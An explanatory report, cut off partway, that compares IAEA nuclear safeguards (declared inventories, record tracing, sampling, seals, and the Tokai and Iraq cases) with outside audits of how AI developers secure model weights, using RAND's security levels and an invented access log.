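# Nuclear Safeguards as a Model for AI Security Audits: Declarations, Records and Inspector Access

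## Nuclear safeguards and claims about model weight security

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material and activities in peaceful use. The state first produces an inventory of its uranium and plutonium, descriptions of the plants that handle them, and a running account of what came in and went out. Inspectors then compare these records with what they can count, measure and film.

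Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models. They mainly have to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. An outsider who wants to check whether a company keeps this promise faces a problem similar to a nuclear inspector's, because the check starts from records that the company wrote.

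In both nuclear safeguards and audits of model weight security, the party under review knows far more than the verifier. It may show only part of what it knows for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding the effort of answering questions, or for dishonest ones. The verifier has to decide how much to check beyond the records it is given.

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with that decision, some of it bad. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system, but found that the weaker version before it had repeatedly missed facilities that states kept secret. Baker was studying treaties between states on the training of large AI models. The security of one company's model weights is a narrower matter, in which the company takes the place of the state and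 an auditor takes the place of the inspectorate.

### What a state has to declare

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its role as inspector of most of the world's nuclear industry comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, this covers material inside and outside large plants, on the state's territory or anywhere else under its control. By Baker's count, only ten states have not committed to forgo nuclear weapons under this treaty or a regional counterpart: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and five that have joined no such treaty.

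A non-nuclear-weapon state carries out Article III by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, the state must first set up its own bookkeeping system. It divides its nuclear industry into areas small enough to tally, and for each area the operator keeps accounting records and operating records. The accounting records cover every inventory change, every measurement behind the figures and every later correction, while the operating records explain how the figures came about. The state must keep both sets for at least five years.

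From the records the state then draws up what it sends to the IAEA:

- an initial report on all material subject to safeguards, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force;
- reports of each change in the inventory, due within 30 days of the end of the month, and a balance after every physical stocktaking;
- a special report, without delay, if material may have gone missing beyond an agreed limit or if a change in its containment has made unauthorised removal possible;
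- design information for each facility, covering its purpose, capacity, location and layout, the path that material takes through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. For a new facility this has to arrive before the nuclear material does.

The detailed records stay in the country, and the reports go to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors may examine the records on site and take their own measurements. One stated purpose of a routine inspection is to check that the reports agree with the records.

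INFCIRC/153 also limits the inspectors. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect industrial secrets, and should make full use of the state's own accounting and avoid duplicating it. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, it can have the IAEA study it on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves, provided that inspectors can examine it again later. The diplomats who drafted the agreement included both independent checking and minimal intrusion as aims, but did not specify exactly when one should take priority over the other.

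### Correct but incomplete

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared.

Suppose a state declares one research reactor with 40 fuel assemblies. Inspectors arrive, count 40, compare the serial numbers with the operator's records and measure a sample. Everything matches. Meanwhile a workshop 20 kilometres away, which appears in no report, holds ten kilograms of plutonium. Every line of the declaration is true, and the declaration is badly incomplete. The inspectors could recount the fuel at the reactor every week for years without learning about the workshop. (Had they found only 39 assemblies, the declaration would have been incorrect, which is the kind of problem that counting does reveal.)

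To test whether a state's declaration is correct, a verifier checks each item in it. Testing whether the declaration is complete requires different work, because the verifier has no list of any items the state left off.

Whether a state has declared everything it should have also depends on the rules. INFCIRC/153 excludes mines and ore processing, and its full procedures begin only once material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities, up to a kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the enriched uranium counted at less than its full weight. Under an arrangement with the IAEA, it may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives. A gap in a declaration therefore doesn't prove cheating, and a verifier has to know what must be declared before calling anything missing.

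The IAEA's mandate covered the completeness of states' declarations from the start. INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But the IAEA acknowledged in a 2002 booklet that, in practice, the system concentrated on declared material and activities until the 1990s. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on a model approved in 1997, was meant to correct this weakness.

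### Model weights and the record of who touched them

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist largely of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. The finished weights can fill terabytes of storage. The standard work on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

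RAND argues for concentrating on the weights mostly because they hold the results of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from the first wave of large chatbots. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, parts of which may be inferred from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Once the thief has the model running, the developer can't take the copy back, and nobody can monitor its use or enforce restrictions on it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had permanently leaked.

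*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer worry about a developer whose models can do most of its AI research. Such models would be worth more to the developer used internally than sold as a product, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal them.

A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so nothing need be missing after a theft. The theft may still leave a trace in the weight-access log, which records which people, programs and machines read, copied or moved the weights, and when. The five invented log lines below show the time, account, machine, action, model, amount of data and approval on file.

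```
2 Mar 09:14  j.okafor     train-14  READ     model-7  1.9 TB  approval 4471
2 Mar 11:30  serving-app  serve-03  READ     model-7  1.9 TB  approval standing
3 Mar 02:41  j.okafor     eval-88   COPY     model-7  1.9 TB  approval none
3 Mar 02:58  admin        eval-88   LOG OFF
3 Mar 06:10  admin        eval-88   LOG ON
```

These lines are a raw log, with entries as the systems wrote them, before anyone selected or edited them. A developer-prepared summary is the developer's account of those entries for an outside reviewer. For these two days, it might read: "On 2 and 3 March, authorised accounts accessed the Model 7 weights three times, each time from a company machine, and our monitoring raised no alert."

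Even if everything in that sentence is true, a reviewer who had only the sentence would not know that someone made a full copy at 2:45 a.m. without approval, or that the machine holding the copy then stopped logging for more than three hours. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an engineer fixing a broken test overnight and the log filling the disk. But a reviewer with the raw log can at least ask who used the admin account and where the copy is now.

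The raw log also has gaps. It has no entries for the hours when logging was off, or for a copy of the weights on a server that never logged anything. Such copies are a realistic concern. RAND says a company's internal network may contain several untracked copies, for instance because researchers moved the weights to another server to work with them.

Developers also have defensible reasons to prefer summaries. Raw logs from a busy company are enormous, and they contain the names of employees and machines and many details of how the defences work, all of which can help an attacker. RAND accepts that developers hold some security information they cannot responsibly share outside the company.

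### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly describe how well a developer protects its weights using a scale from the same RAND report. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Rough upper size of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
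| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a developer would need, including those from the levels below. At SL1, the log has to show which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the developer records every sensitive interaction, including changes to code or settings that affect security, in a log that can be added to but not edited. The developer also has to prevent copies of the weights that break the rules, or search for them regularly. SL3 adds continuous monitoring by people and by software that looks for anomalies, and SL4 adds hardware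 protection for the logs. An SL1 log is therefore much weaker evidence than an SL4 log, because nothing in RAND's SL1 list stops an administrator from rewriting the entries afterwards.

The security levels are less exact than they sound. RAND says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen from one forgotten copy.

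RAND has extended the scale since 2024 without revising it. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues applied the same approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) to the ideas and techniques behind AI models, which can leak in a conversation. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. They kept the 2024 descriptions of the five attackers, including their budgets. They note that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A claim of "SL4" alone is therefore now unclear about which asset it refers to.

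The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit, gives engineering details for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. It would require developers to keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection and to physically cap the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is version 0.1 and does not change RAND's scale.

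RAND considers it difficult, and even controversial, to decide whether a real system meets one of these levels. Anyone who checks this for an outside audience will be working from a log, or a summary of one. They will have to decide, as IAEA inspectors have since the 1970s, when to trust records that the inspected party wrote about itself, and how much direct access they need to the sites, people and raw data behind those records.

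## How inspectors check a declared inventory

A routine inspection checks whether a state's account of its nuclear material matches the actual material. Inspectors start from the state's reports, trace the figures back to the slips workers filled in when they weighed or moved material, and then measure some of the material. The IAEA (2022) defines each step in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

To illustrate the steps, this section uses an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide powder. On the day of the inspection, its store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. Workers on a production line next to the store open cans, blend the powder and press it into pellets.

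### Drawing the boundaries

The state submits the plant's design information before any plutonium arrives. Inspectors visit the finished building to confirm that it matches the drawings, and they keep the right to check it again until they have verified that the plant is decommissioned.

The IAEA also uses the drawings to set the boundaries of the material balance areas, the units for which the operator keeps separate accounts. The operator must be able to measure all material that crosses a boundary and, at stocktaking, all material inside it. In the invented plant, the store is one area and the production line is another. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate but require more measuring, because there are more boundaries. A state can also ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can tally what enters and leaves without studying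 the step.

On a routine visit, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points", the locations that the IAEA and the state have agreed on in advance. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may make some routine visits without notice, but an operator usually knows when the inspectors are coming and which rooms they will see.

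### Tracing a figure back to its source

Suppose workers move 25 cans, containing a total of 50.0 kg of plutonium, from the store to the production line over a year. After each month in which cans move, the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report, which gives each batch, the date it moved, and the areas it left and entered.

The operator usually takes stock of everything on hand once a year. Within 30 days, the state sends a material balance report, which sets out the opening stock, the year's changes, the closing stock and any difference between the books and the stocktaking. An attached physical inventory listing itemises every batch the operator found.

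At the plant, the inspectors compare these reports with the operator's general ledger, the master record of inventory changes. If the state reported a transfer of 50.0 kg and the ledger shows 52.0 kg, someone made a mistake or changed the figure before the report reached the IAEA in Vienna.

Agreement between the report and the ledger proves little by itself, because a clerk could have entered the same false figure in both. Inspectors therefore trace ledger entries back to source documents, such as weighing slips, laboratory results, shipping papers and delivery receipts signed by both sender and receiver. They also compare the accounts with the operating records. At a reactor, for example, they can use the record of power output to estimate separately how much plutonium the fuel should now contain. A false entry would go undetected only if it were consistent with papers that several people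 wrote at different times for different purposes.

Staff at IAEA headquarters also match each reported shipment with the receipt reported by the receiving plant or state, which they couldn't do from one plant's records alone. An operator who invents a shipment to explain missing plutonium therefore needs an accomplice to report its arrival.

The inspectors then update the book inventory. They start with the figure from the previous inspection, add every increase since then and subtract every decrease, which gives the amount that should be in the area that day. The operator gives them an itemised list that should add up to the same amount, and they check it against the material on the shelves. They count the cans, read the identification numbers, weigh cans and measure the neutrons or gamma rays that the plutonium emits. For the most exact results, they take small samples and send them to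 a laboratory.

The inspectors need the measurements because the operator or the state produces every document in the chain. If a thief empties a can, refills it with something equally heavy and leaves the documents alone, the weighing slip will still match the ledger and the ledger will still match the report. Weighing the can again would not reveal the substitution, but a radiation measurement would.

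### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't measure everything on every visit, so the IAEA sets a target for how much missing material their checks should be able to detect. It bases this target on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits most readily, and it makes up at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the smallest masses that could explode.

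Inspectors also have to discover diverted material early enough for other states to react. The IAEA's timeliness goals, listed in the 2001 edition of its glossary, roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if it already had the necessary plants and had tested the process.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Timeliness goal |
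|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure plutonium oxide, as in the invented plant | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, monthly inspections are too infrequent to ensure that inspectors detect a diversion before a state can make weapon components. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the components ready nearly three weeks before the next one. The IAEA accepts still longer intervals in states where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist, because such a state is less likely to have a hidden plant ready to process the material. The one-month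 goal remains in use. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had reminded Iran of the goal for highly enriched uranium in a July 2025 letter.

### How many cans to check

To get 8 kg from the hypothetical store, a diverter has to empty four of the 200 cans. The inspectors do not know which four, so they choose cans at random and must work out how many they need to check.

Call the number of cans N, the number of falsified cans d and the number of checks n. The chance that the sample misses one particular falsified can is 1 − n/N. The chance b that it misses all d of them is therefore roughly

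b = (1 − n/N)^d

This is an approximation, because inspectors do not check the same can twice and so each choice slightly changes the odds for the next. Taking the d-th root of both sides and solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, which leaves a 10% chance of missing it, so b is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, which they round up to 88 cans. An exact calculation for 88 cans gives a 9.6% chance of a miss, so the approximation is slightly conservative.

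Checking 44% of the store to reach 90% confidence is a lot of work for one visit. The IAEA also uses detection levels of 50% and 20%, which would require checking only 32 and 11 cans. A bigger store needs more checks. Detecting four empty cans among 2,000 with the same 90% confidence would take 876.

A diverter might take 40 grams from every can. The declared contents of every can would then be false, so the rule would call for only three checks. But each can would be just 2% short, and a quick radiation check that easily exposes an empty can could miss so small a difference. Inspectors therefore often divide their sample, using a fast method on many cans to find large shortfalls and a precise method on a few to find small ones.

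The calculation assumes that the inspectors' instruments detect every falsified can they check and that the list is complete. Inspectors sampling from the list will never select a can that the operator left off it, however large the sample, and the same would be true of an entry missing from a computer log.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Repeating 88 measurements every month would be slow and would expose inspectors to radiation. Once inspectors have verified the cans, they can seal them and put a camera in the room. If the seals are intact at the next visit, the inspectors can largely rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since it was last verified.

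A seal is meant to show afterwards that a container has been opened, not to prevent someone from opening it. A passive seal closes a loop of wire or optical fibre and carries a unique number and markings, which inspectors check for signs of tampering or substitution. An active seal contains electronics that monitor the loop continuously, log each opening and closing, and protect the log with cryptography. With either type, inspectors also have to examine the container itself, because someone could cut through a wall and leave the seal intact.

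Seals are most useful where inspectors can't reach the material. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, with the fuel locked inside the core. At the annual stocktaking, inspectors rely on the seal they placed on the closed core, and they verify the fuel itself when the operator next opens the core. During an inspection, seals also stop an operator from getting the same can counted twice by moving it to a room inspectors haven't visited yet. The IAEA can inspect two plants at once to catch one borrowing material from the other for the day.

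Inspectors now rely on seals and surveillance cameras for much of the routine work. In 2025, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

When a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any was stolen, since there may be an innocent explanation, such as a worker cutting the seal in an emergency. They need access to do this, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported that they lacked it at Iranian sites affected by the June 2025 war. A new measurement can establish what is there now, but if material is missing, it may not reveal when it left or where it went.

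### The material balance

In the store, the records should match the cans on the shelves exactly. The cans are separate items, so even one missing can needs an explanation. But on the production line, a small difference is normal when the operator closes the year's accounts, because powder sticks to equipment, some of it ends up as scrap, and every weighing and laboratory analysis has some error.

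That difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose the production line started the year with 100.0 kg of plutonium, received 50.0 kg from the store and shipped 45.0 kg as finished fuel. The operator finds 104.2 kg at the end of the year:

100.0 + 50.0 − 45.0 − 104.2 = 0.8 kg

According to the records, 105.0 kg should be there, but 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, it may be dust in the ventilation, or it may never have existed because somebody measured the deliveries as slightly heavier than they were.

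Whether 0.8 kg is suspicious depends on how well the plant measures. The IAEA's benchmark for a plutonium fuel plant, which dates from the 1970s, is a standard deviation of 0.5%, or about 0.53 kg for 105 kg of material. The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around the true value. If nothing were missing, about 95% of balances would fall within two standard deviations of zero, between −1.05 and +1.05 kg, so 0.8 kg would not raise an alarm. If better measurement cut the standard deviation to 0.2 kg, the same 0.8 kg would be four standard deviations from zero. Inspectors would then look for a cause, because chance alone would almost never produce that result.

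A balance can look normal even when material is missing. A diverter could take a little powder without falsifying anything, hoping that the loss passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). It is easier at larger plants, because the error grows with the amount of material. For reprocessing plants, which chemically extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA's benchmark for the standard deviation of this error is 1%. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, that would be 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If inspectors raised an alarm when the missing amount exceeded three standard deviations, a diverter who took 8 kg would set it off only about 2% of the time.

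Adding up the balances over several years helps, but how much depends on the type of measurement error. Suppose the invented production line came up 0.8 kg short ten years in a row, for a total of 8 kg. If the errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total would be only about 1.7 kg. A shortage of 8 kg would then stand out. If the errors all came from one badly calibrated scale, they would add up instead. The standard deviation would be about 5.3 kg, and the shortage could still be due to measurement error alone. Inspectors therefore need to understand the operator's measuring system as well as its results. They watch the operator calibrate instruments, have the operator measure standards that the IAEA supplies, and compare the operator's measurements with their own.

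### Tokai: large discrepancies with no diversion found

Two plants at Tokai, about 100 km north of Tokyo, tested the method on a much larger scale. One made reactor fuel from plutonium and the other reprocessed spent fuel. Both accumulated discrepancies of many significant quantities, but nobody found a diversion at either.

In May 1994 Japanese officials acknowledged that about 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up as dust at the fuel plant. The dust was inside 17 glove boxes, sealed chambers in which workers handle material through built-in gloves. The expected residue was about 1.5 kg per box, but three of the boxes held 43 kg between them, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). Officials had known of the problem since 1988 but disclosed the amount only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, obtained the figure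 from the IAEA. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure.

Japanese officials replied that the plutonium was not missing. They said they knew it was in the boxes and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue that April. Jinzaburo Takagi, a nuclear physicist and prominent critic of the industry, also thought diversion unlikely. But he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, that other countries might suspect diversion if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium was.

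Takagi had a point, because dust inside a large box is hard to measure. The official measurement error was 10%, and some engineers put it at 15%. On 70 kg, that is 7 to 10.5 kg, roughly one significant quantity. The inspectors could confirm that most of the plutonium was in the boxes, but they could not rule out from the dust measurements that a bomb's worth had gone elsewhere.

By May 1994, six years after officials learned of the build-up, the plant had begun to replace some of the boxes, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each.

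The discrepancy at the reprocessing plant was between two figures for the same fuel. Power companies used a computer model to calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, and the plant dissolved the fuel and measured the plutonium in a tank. From the plant's start in 1977 to September 2002, the measured total was 206 kg less than the calculated one, an average of about one significant quantity a year. Dawn reported in January 2003 that enough plutonium for 25 bombs was unaccounted for, though an official attributed the shortfall mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation.

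In April 2003 Japan's science ministry published a breakdown in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting:

| Plutonium | Where the ministry said it went |
|---|---|
| 106 kg | Into liquid waste, with sludge washed from filters, without passing through the measuring tank |
| 29 kg | Lost to radioactive decay before the plant measured it, which the accounts had ignored until 1994 |
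| 12 kg | Discarded with the metal tubes that had held the fuel |
| 59 kg | Not traced; attributed to errors in measurement and calculation |

Tracing documents back to their source could not have solved the problem, because the largest item, the 106 kg, never reached the measuring tank and so the plant had no measurement slip for it. The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977, but it did not agree with Japan to take random samples from the waste tanks until 1996. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the results, which Japan received in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then worked with the IAEA and the Japanese authorities on better ways to measure the waste. It also developed a neutron detector with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to estimate how much plutonium stuck to the discarded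 tubes.

Press coverage of the correction, such as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), focused on the drop from 206 to 59 kg. But 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities. The ministry considered it reasonable because it was only about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, and the IAEA confirmed the corrected figures. This is a fair argument that error could explain the remainder, but not proof that it did. Random errors would have largely cancelled over 25 years, so a lasting bias, perhaps in the power companies' model, seems a likelier explanation.

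Because the accounts alone could not rule out diversion, the ministry and the IAEA also relied on seals and cameras, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits under the Additional Protocol. They found no sign that anyone had removed plutonium. The final figures came about five years after the waste samples exposed the disagreement. The ministry said it regretted the delay and would try to resolve any similar problem faster.

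## Iraq: correct declarations beside an undeclared programme

In Iraq, unlike at Tokai, inspectors found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, the government spent about ten years secretly learning to enrich uranium and design a bomb.

Iraq had belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since 1969. Its declared facilities, all at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, were two research reactors, one Soviet-built and one French, a small laboratory that made fuel, and a store. The reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, so inspectors had good reason to keep count of the fuel, and they never detected a diversion. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they came twice a year, and the areas they inspected covered not much more than a quarter of the site.

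That conclusion held up fairly well. In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive its army out of Kuwait, and the raids wrecked Tuwaitha. When inspectors returned in May, they feared the fuel had disappeared, but Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. The staff showed the inspectors where it was and helped to measure it.

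Iraq had also cheated inside a declared reactor. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the 1991 inspectors, describes how Iraqi scientists loaded uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and used it to make about 3 grams of plutonium. They made another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

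### What Iraq had left out

Iraq's main route to bomb material was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and sends it through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. The process is slow and uses enormous amounts of electricity, but Iraq had cheap power to spare.

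Experts outside Iraq no longer considered calutrons a realistic way to make a bomb, and export controls did not cover the parts. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which looked harmless, and did the final machining itself.

Scientists developed the machines at Tuwaitha and then built a production plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. The main hall had room for 70 large separators. Davis and Kay estimated that a full hall working as designed could produce 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the bombing started, only eight separators were running. By Iraq's account, the plant had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, which contains about 24 grams of uranium-235. The programme was large and well engineered, but it had not produced anything close to a bomb's worth of material, and nobody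 knows whether all 70 machines would have worked.

Iraq was also building a copy of Tarmiya in the north, a factory for gas centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium) at Al Furat, and a weapons development centre at Al Atheer. It had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

Much of the laboratory work took place at Tuwaitha. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, list calutron tests, plutonium separation, chemical enrichment research and work on the neutron source that starts a bomb's chain reaction. All of this was done in parts of the site that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had not visited, some of them next to the buildings inspectors entered every six months.

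### What the inspectors lacked

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement, but the agreement did not require it to report everything it was hiding. Rosenthal and colleagues' account allows a rough division:

| What Iraq had when the war began | Did it have to tell the IAEA? |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at Tarmiya and Tuwaitha, using uranium | Yes |
| A plant at Al Jesira that converted uranium into feed for enrichment | Yes |
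| Enrichment plants still under construction | Not until 180 days before nuclear material arrived |
| More than 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from its own ore | No, because it was not yet pure enough for the full reporting rules |
| Workshops making parts for calutrons and centrifuges | No, because they held no nuclear material |
| Imported enrichment equipment | No, and neither did the exporting country |

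Inspectors also had no routine right to enter undeclared buildings, even at Tuwaitha. The IAEA later argued that the wider access in the Additional Protocol would have prevented most of the hidden work there.

Elsewhere, a right of entry would have been of little use to inspectors who didn't know where to go. Even the coalition learned that Tarmiya was important partly by luck. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. The coalition sent heavy bombers only after seeing this.

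Some governments knew more than the IAEA. In the year before the war, they were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they did not give the agency evidence about where in Iraq to look. Davis and Kay wrote that the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies and would probably have turned such information down. The agency also did not systematically review press reports and other public sources, although newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq.

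If the agency considered the information from a state inadequate, it could request a special inspection, which could have taken inspectors beyond the declared buildings. By 1991 it had never requested one, and no member of the treaty had asked it to do so in Iraq. Officials had come to see special inspections as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya in 1990 would have been enough.

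A less drastic option was to wipe surfaces in the declared buildings and test for stray particles from undeclared work nearby. IAEA inspectors first used this method, environmental sampling, in Iraq after the war. The old agreement would in principle have allowed it, and at Tuwaitha it might have picked up traces from neighbouring buildings.

The IAEA's reluctance to use its powers therefore made things worse, but it is hard to blame the whole failure on that. The inspectors were a short walk from the secret laboratories but had no right to enter them, and at Tarmiya they had no reason even to ask for access.

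### Resolution 687

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare its weapons of mass destruction and the means of making them, and to let inspectors destroy, remove or disable them. The IAEA set up a special Action Team to handle the nuclear part. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and supported the nuclear teams with transport, communications and intelligence.

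The inspectors could now go to any site, question anyone, take documents and stop traffic in and out of a facility while they searched it. Iraq had no say over their nationality or equipment. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the Action Team, considers this one of the most intrusive inspection regimes ever forced on a defeated state.

Hardly anyone expected the work to take long, since Iraq could not freely export oil until it had disarmed. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, recalled in an oral history interview that he had planned for six months (Krasno, *Rolf Ekeus*, 1998).

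In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. In a second, nine days later, it admitted to some further material and facilities but not to an enrichment programme. The first inspection team found Tuwaitha stripped of equipment, with rubble spread to cover traces of earlier work and signs that records had been burned. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that purpose. Veterans of the Manhattan Project later studied the team's photographs, and a defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge calutron project.

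### The trucks

While the first team was preparing its findings, reconnaissance showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and moving them by truck. On 23 June guards refused to let the second team into the military site where the discs had gone, and the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When the guards opened the gate three days later, the site was empty.

Until then, the inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of each visit. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah, acting on satellite information that Washington had sent to team leader David Kay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992). Guards again refused entry but let some of the team climb a water tower. From the top, they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back.

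Other inspectors drove about 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired shots, then stopped and searched the photographers, who kept their film. Iraq later assembled a different convoy at Fallujah and let the team inspect it. After two days, the team established that none of the photographed equipment was on it.

The pictures made further denial difficult. Under threat of stronger sanctions, Iraq handed over a list of equipment on 7 July and admitted to three methods of enrichment. It still said the work was peaceful, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq Discloses Nuclear Program* reported, but American and British diplomats did not believe it.

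### The parking lot

The inspectors needed the programme's papers to find out what the enrichment was for, but Iraq had been moving them around since the inspections began. On 23 September, a team of 45 led by Kay, again acting on an intelligence tip, entered a building in central Baghdad at dawn and found reports on bomb design. Iraqi officials refused to let the team keep the documents it had collected, but inspectors got two important progress reports out.

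The next morning the team searched a second site, across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. They found personnel and purchasing records and refused to give them back. Iraqi forces then held the team in the parking lot for four days, with organised demonstrations nearby and television crews filming. The inspectors photographed some papers and read others aloud over a satellite telephone. They slept on the documents so that nobody could take them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* (1991). Iraq let them leave with the papers in return for copying and listing them jointly.

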